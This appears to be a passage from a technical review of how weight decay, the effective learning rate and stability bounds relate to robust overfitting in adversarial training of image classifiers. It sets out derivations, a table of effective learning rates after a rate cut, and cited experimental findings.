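For the usual recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum 0.9, the equilibrium angle is 0.42 degrees per step at a weight decay of 5e-4 and 0.26 degrees at 2e-4, a ratio of $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. The learning rate enters the formula in the same way, so in a fully scale-invariant network the weight decay sweeps are also learning-rate sweeps. Cutting the learning rate tenfold multiplies the angle by $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$.

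Experiments on standard training support the main idea. Van Laarhoven trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 over a grid of learning rates and weight decay values, and test error stayed roughly constant along the diagonals where a higher learning rate offsets a lower weight decay. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, weight decay had no effect except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without weight decay, the effective learning rate of a ResNet-32's first layer fell tenfold in 50 epochs. It also reports that the effective rate explains nearly all of weight decay's benefit in batch-normalised networks.

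The formulas do not give the best rotation speed for robust accuracy. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call the product $\eta\lambda$ the intrinsic learning rate. In their standard training on CIFAR, networks with a smaller product took longer to settle, but once settled they reached higher clean accuracy after the final learning-rate cut. Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did better with the larger product. Robust and clean accuracy may favour different speeds, but this theory does not model attacks, so it cannot explain why.

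Real networks are also only partly scale-invariant. The final layer usually has no normalisation after it, so weight decay there still limits the size of the scores. Li and colleagues had to freeze that layer and the batch normalisation parameters to make their networks exactly scale-invariant.

### Why a late cut leaves the equilibrium behind

After a learning-rate cut, the weights keep their old length for a while, so the effective learning rate at first falls by the full factor of ten. The weights then slowly shorten, and the effective rate climbs back to 0.32 of its old value. Wan and colleagues calculated that after dividing the rate by $k$, the new equilibrium takes at least

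$$\frac{(1-\mu)\ln k}{4\eta\lambda}$$

steps, where $\eta$ must be the rate after the cut to match their ImageNet runs. For a cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at a weight decay of 5e-4 this is about 11,500 steps, or 29 epochs of CIFAR-10. At 2e-4 it is 74 epochs. For a second cut, to 0.001, it is 294 epochs at 5e-4, and the usual 200-epoch schedule leaves only 50.

Li and colleagues' solution for the weight length gives the path in between, assuming that the gradient size $g$ stays constant and that momentum speeds up the approach by a factor of $1/(1-\mu)$. The table shows the effective learning rate after the learning rate is cut from 0.1 to 0.01, as a fraction of its value just before the cut.

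| Epochs after the cut | Weight decay 5e-4 | Weight decay 2e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Equilibrium | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The best robust checkpoint usually comes within a few epochs of the first learning-rate cut. That leaves weight decay little time to change the effective learning rate after the cut, so its benefit at that checkpoint must come mostly from the long phase before the cut, when the weights reach equilibrium within a few epochs. This fits Pang and colleagues' control, in which cutting the rate earlier did not make up for weak decay. Their 110-epoch schedule leaves no time for the weights to reach a new equilibrium after the cut.

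Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why stopping soon after the last learning-rate cut works well in standard training. The network first settles into a low point of the loss, then the rising effective learning rate brings back noise and worsens the result. This is unlikely to be the main cause of robust overfitting, although the timing is similar. Returning noise should also make the network fit its training images less well, but its robust accuracy on those images keeps climbing.

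Wan and colleagues skip the slow transition by dividing the length of the scale-invariant weights by $\sqrt[4]{k}$ when the learning rate is cut by a factor of $k$, which is 1.78 for a tenfold cut. The same rescaling could be tested in adversarial training. If robust overfitting still began just as fast, the slow recovery of the effective learning rate could not be responsible. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) extends the analysis of transitions and equilibria to individual neurons.

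### Noise as the regulariser

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, object that the effective learning rate applies only to scale-invariant weights and does not explain why a higher rate should generalise better. In their account, a network that classifies every training image correctly can push its cross-entropy loss towards zero by scaling up its scores, and the gradient noise vanishes with the loss. Weight decay limits this growth and, with a high learning rate, keeps both the loss and the noise above zero.

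They conjecture that the average network along such a noisy path minimises a different objective,

$$L_\lambda(w) + \eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J(w)\|_F^2$$

where $L_\lambda$ is the loss with its L2 penalty and $J$, the Jacobian, measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in the weights. The noise scale $\sigma$ grows with $\eta\lambda$. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18 had its lowest test error along a curve of roughly constant $\eta\lambda$, while the Jacobian norm fell steadily as the product rose. In another experiment, networks that ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm had different test errors, which is further evidence against the idea that small weights are what helps.

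D'Angelo and colleagues did not test robustness, and there are two difficulties in applying their account to it. First, their Jacobian concerns changes in the weights, while an attacker changes the image, so a smoother response to weight changes would also have to mean a smoother response to image changes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* assumes such a link and finds some support for it in standard networks. Second, before the learning-rate cut, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 keeps the loss well above zero anyway, because the network cannot fit most of the perturbed images. Weight decay is therefore less necessary at that stage to keep the noise from vanishing. It might matter more after the cut, when robust training accuracy rises above 80%.

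Their results support the idea that weight averaging can replace a learning-rate cut. Both methods kept the benefit of the noisy phase, and averaging did slightly better in their runs.

### Stability bounds

Another branch of theory deals with adversarial training directly and concerns how much the trained network would change if one training image were different. An algorithm is uniformly stable if the resulting change in loss is always small, in which case the average gap between training loss and test loss is also small. Xing, Song and Cheng argued in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* that adversarial training is less stable than standard training because its loss has kinks. A slight change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one corner of the allowed region to another, which abruptly changes the gradient.

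Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, made the size of the jump explicit. If the ordinary loss is smooth, the adversarial gradients at two nearby weight vectors can differ by an extra amount of up to $\eta_\epsilon = 2L_z\epsilon$, where $L_z$ measures how fast the gradient changes with the image. Now run SGD twice, on two training sets of $n$ images that differ in one image. For a convex loss with small enough steps, the two runs drift apart as follows:

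1. When both runs draw the same image, a step of size $\alpha_t$ moves them apart by at most $\alpha_t\eta_\epsilon$.
2. When they draw the image that differs, which happens once in $n$ steps on average, the step adds at most $2\alpha_t L$, where $L$ bounds the size of the gradient.
3. Adding up all $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$ turns the distance between the weights into a difference in loss.

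The result is

$$\text{generalisation gap} \;\le\; L\Big(2L_z\epsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

The bound grows with the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ and with the sum of the learning rates, so it depends directly on the schedule. But training error falls as that sum grows. For a constant learning rate, the sum that best balances the two is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ when the term in $\epsilon$ dominates. Making $\epsilon$ four times larger would then halve the best amount of training, which is an argument for early stopping.

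The bound above omits weight decay, but the same derivation can include it. With an L2 penalty, each step also shrinks the distance between the two runs by a fraction $\alpha_t\lambda$. The distance then never exceeds $(2L_z\epsilon + 2L/n)/\lambda$, however long training lasts. Raising $\lambda$ from 2e-4 to 5e-4 lowers this limit by a factor of 2.5. This is the most direct theoretical reason for weight decay to help against robust overfitting, but the argument requires a convex loss.

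The bound does not match the timing of robust overfitting in experiments. On the 200-epoch piecewise schedule, nearly all robust overfitting happens after the first learning-rate cut, although those epochs add only 5% to the sum of the learning rates. Wang and colleagues held the rate at 0.1 for 1,000 epochs, which makes the sum more than nine times larger, and saw no robust overfitting. Neither result contradicts an upper bound, which may be far above the true gap, but the sum of the learning rates does not track the gap in deep networks.

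The bound's dependence on the number of images is also too pessimistic. Its term in $\epsilon$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, yet Wang, Pang and colleagues removed robust overfitting by training on enough generated images. The bound rises steadily with the perturbation limit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting peaked at around 10/255 and then declined. Xiao and colleagues still improved on the earlier bound that Xing and colleagues used, which is the same for every $\epsilon$ and so cannot distinguish adversarial training at 16/255 from training with almost no attack.

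Xiao and colleagues also show that early stopping, cyclic schedules and weight averaging improve stability in theory. For cyclic schedules, the improvement depends on the peak learning rate. Rice and colleagues' cyclic schedule roughly doubles the sum of the learning rates, which roughly doubles the stability bound.

Later work keeps much of this structure. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) proves a similar bound for networks of computers that train together and exchange their models. This bound also assumes convex losses and grows with $\epsilon$ and the sum of the learning rates. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) still assumes approximate smoothness and small steps. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* drops these assumptions about the adversarial loss and traces robust overfitting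 to the sign function in PGD, which can turn a tiny change in the gradient into a full-sized change in the perturbation. The sign function cannot be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues also used PGD in their run at a constant learning rate, and that run did not overfit.
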